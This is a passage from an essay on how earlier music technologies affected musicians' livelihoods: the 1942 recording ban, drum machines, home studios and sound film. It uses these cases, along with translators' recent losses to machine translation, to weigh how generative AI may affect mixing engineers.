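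The companies agreed to pay a fee on each record, from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent disc to five cents on a $2 one. The money, more than $4.5 million, went into a fund that paid musicians to give nearly 19,000 free performances in places such as schools and veterans' hospitals. In the first year, most union branches received only $10.43 per member, about a quarter of the fee for one three-hour recording session.

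The union didn't get the radio jobs it wanted. Stations could still play as many records as they liked, and in 1949 only 501 of more than 2,100 AM stations employed musicians year-round. A government panel doubted that radio had displaced live music, which the union disputed. British radio had stricter rules. From the mid-1930s to the late 1980s, "needletime" restrictions limited how much recorded music it could play, to protect the musicians who played live on air, according to Cloonan in *Getting the Needle*.

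Some singers may have gained from the American ban, because it applied only to instrumentalists and record companies kept recording vocal groups. The University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942* connects the strike with the decline of big bands and the rise of singers and small jazz groups after the war. But big bands were also expensive, so they might well have declined without the strike.

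The strike won money because the companies eventually needed new recordings. Engineers who went on strike today would have less bargaining power against the makers of song generators, who have already trained their models on millions of existing recordings.

### Drum machines and synthesisers

In January 1982 the American singer Barry Manilow toured Britain with synthesisers instead of the orchestra he had used before. That May, the Central London branch of Britain's Musicians' Union passed a motion to ban synthesisers, drum machines and any other electronic device that could imitate conventional instruments. MusicRadar describes this as a ban by the whole union that the union hardly enforced. *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* (Duxson, 2022) reports that the motion never became official policy and that the union's executive later passed a more nuanced resolution.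 Some synthesiser players briefly formed their own organisation.

The union's general secretary, John Morton, gave a narrower account of its aims in One Two Testing's *Overtones* (1985). He had no objection to bands using synthesisers on their own records, but he objected to an arranger hiring two string players and a synthesiser to avoid paying a full string section. American musicians had similar fears. In 1984 pickets met Don Lewis at a convention centre in Oakland, California, because he could imitate a whole band with linked keyboards, according to Tedium's *Forty-Seven Heartbeats Beating Like a Drum* (2025).

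Synthesisers also weakened musicians' threats to strike. During a dispute over how many players it had to hire, the Washington Opera performed *Don Carlo* with two pianos and one synthesiser, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Strike Out the Band*.

Morton expected drummers to become drum machine programmers, and some did. Jimmy Bralower was a session drummer in New York when someone brought a Roland TR-808 into the studio, and it played rhythms he couldn't. He learned to program it, worked on albums by Peter Gabriel and Steve Winwood, and later became a record company executive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beat at their own game* (2003).

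Hal Blaine, who had drummed on 42 number-one songs, was less fortunate. He had constant work in the 1960s and early 1970s, but he stopped getting calls in the following decade, and he later sold about 150 of his gold records. He blamed drum machines, but musical fashion had also changed, more bands were playing on their own records, and he had been through an expensive divorce. Another well-known drummer of the 1970s ended up working at a car dealership.

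The drum machine changed Bralower's role and at least partly displaced Blaine. Bralower's new skill was valuable because few other people had it. By 2003, according to the producer Rick Rubin, anyone with a good idea for a beat could program one. Rubin also thought hip hop had given listeners a taste for perfectly regular machine rhythms. If so, a session drummer couldn't win the work back just by playing better.

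We can learn little about drummers in particular from the available figures. Britain's Musicians' Union kept about 38,000 members through the early 1980s, but it accepted anyone who earned money from playing and didn't check whether they still did. The AFM's Los Angeles branch shrank from 16,000 members to under 9,000 by 2003. In the five years to 2003, the number of musicians contracted for recordings fell from over 30,000 to 23,500. These are presumably bookings rather than individual musicians, since the branch had far fewer members. Album sales were also falling, and film companies were moving recording work abroad, so electronic instruments can't explain the whole decline.

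### Home recording and large studios

Large recording studios were already under pressure in the 1980s. In the Los Angeles Times article *Record Studios Face the Music*, one Los Angeles studio operator said average after-tax profit had fallen from 22% to 10%. Large studios were competing with hundreds of studios in the homes of rock stars and producers, while equipment costs rose and record companies spent less.

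Cheap computers and recording software then made home studios affordable to far more people. By 2009 as many as half of Los Angeles's studios had closed or become private, according to a newspaper report cited in Concentrate's *Check 1-2, 1-2*. The same article repeats a Michigan musician's secondhand claim that 60% of Nashville's studios closed between 2008 and 2011. Exclaim! reports that several Toronto studios that once dominated Canadian recording disappeared. Illegal downloading also cut record companies' budgets in these years, so some studios would probably have closed even without the software.

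Equipment makers gained, as did musicians with little money. Sales of music hardware rose from $140 million in 1999 to almost $500 million in 2008, according to Concentrate. US census figures show that the number of commercial studios and the number of people working in sound recording both grew between 1997 and 2002, because producers were opening small studios of their own. But the new work was less secure. In 2006, Air Studios in London took all its recording engineers off the payroll, which left them to find work as freelancers.

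*A Creative Industry in Transition* (Hracs, 2012) documented the spread of independent digital production in Canada. *DIY in decline* (Hracs, 2015) drew on interviews with 51 independent musicians in Toronto and 14 other people in the city's music industry. The musicians could now record, mix and sell their music without a label or a large studio, but so could everyone else. With so many musicians competing for a fixed number of venues, some played for nothing or even paid to get on stage. One musician estimated that only about 10% of the job involved music.

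Some of these musicians eventually decided that doing everything themselves was inefficient and started paying specialists again. This is encouraging for engineers, since it suggests that people who can do a job themselves may still prefer to hire someone. However, the specialists they mentioned, such as managers, photographers and web designers, did work that recording software didn't do.

### The occupation and the people in it

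The AFM's membership fell from 146,326 in 1929 to 101,111 in 1934, then recovered and later grew quickly. Theatres cut only about 14,000 jobs in those years, so the Depression must explain much of the 45,000 drop. The end of Prohibition in 1933 helped the recovery, because nightclubs and restaurants that could sell alcohol again also hired bands.

A history of the union could therefore describe sound film as a temporary setback, but a cinema violinist who was 50 in 1930 gained nothing when a nightclub hired a young saxophonist in 1936. She couldn't easily turn to teaching either. Izod points out that pupils who wanted a musical career were hard to find because so many unemployed professionals were already competing for jobs, while radio and the gramophone made learning an instrument less attractive to amateurs.

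The growth of recording also created occupations that hardly existed in 1926, including mixing, a good example of the new tasks in economists' task model. But few cinema musicians can have become mixing engineers. Sound film is a counterexample to the claim that new tools have *always* changed musicians' roles without eliminating them. People have continued to earn money from music after every new technology, but that could remain true even if most of today's mixing engineers had to find other work.

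### Instruments and finished music

A common objection to comparing AI with the drum machine is that a drum machine does nothing until someone with a musical aim programs it. The same is true of recording software. When one musician lost work to these tools, another, such as Bralower, usually gained some. An advertising agency can get a finished track from a song generator without involving anyone with musical training.

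Recordings have supplied finished music for over a century, so generative AI is not new in that respect. A café owner with a jukebox didn't need a musician, and neither did a cinema owner with a Vitaphone sound system. Sampling even lets a producer take a drummer's performance from an old record and build a new song around it.

This reply is correct, but it isn't reassuring, because it makes the cinema orchestra a better precedent for generative AI than the drum machine, and about three-quarters of theatre musicians' jobs disappeared. Audiences' fondness for live musicians did little to protect those jobs, since people bought tickets to see the film. Mixing engineers are in a similar position, because people play a song for the singer.

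In one way, generative AI could do more damage to music jobs than recordings did, because it competes for the composing and recording work that earlier technologies created or left to people. People still had to play the music on a record or film soundtrack, and a record couldn't be changed to suit a customer. A bank that wanted 30 seconds of cheerful music ending on its slogan had to commission it, but a generator can now make that track.

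AI may replace people more slowly than sound film replaced cinema musicians. A cinema owner could replace a whole orchestra with one purchase and didn't much care who had played the music. A singer usually cares a lot about how her own record sounds, and she may want software to mix it but not to write it. Producers who help artists decide what to make are better protected than cinema musicians were, but people who supply anonymous background music are hardly safer than those musicians.

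### Translators

Translation is a more recent case in which clients can get finished work from software. A shop owner can paste her product descriptions into a free program and publish them in French without speaking to a translator.

The newest estimate, by Siddiq and Zhang, is that translators' contracts on Upwork were 9.6% lower in the year to March 2026, relative to unexposed work. Teutloff and colleagues found a 23% fall in posts for translation between Western European languages. Both estimates measure only changes after ChatGPT's release, so they leave out any work that translators had already lost to free translation software, which had been common for years by then.

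Besides losing contracts, many translators have moved to the lower-paid correction work described earlier. If a translator loses 9.6% of her contracts, and half of the rest become corrections that pay 40% less, her income falls by about 28%, even though her role has changed rather than disappeared.

Even so, translators' work seems to have declined much more slowly than cinema musicians' did. One reason may be that a company can use software for its emails and still hire a translator for a contract, where a mistake could be expensive. A client who can't read the translation also needs someone she trusts to check it. Mixing engineers don't have this advantage, because a singer can judge a mix by ear.
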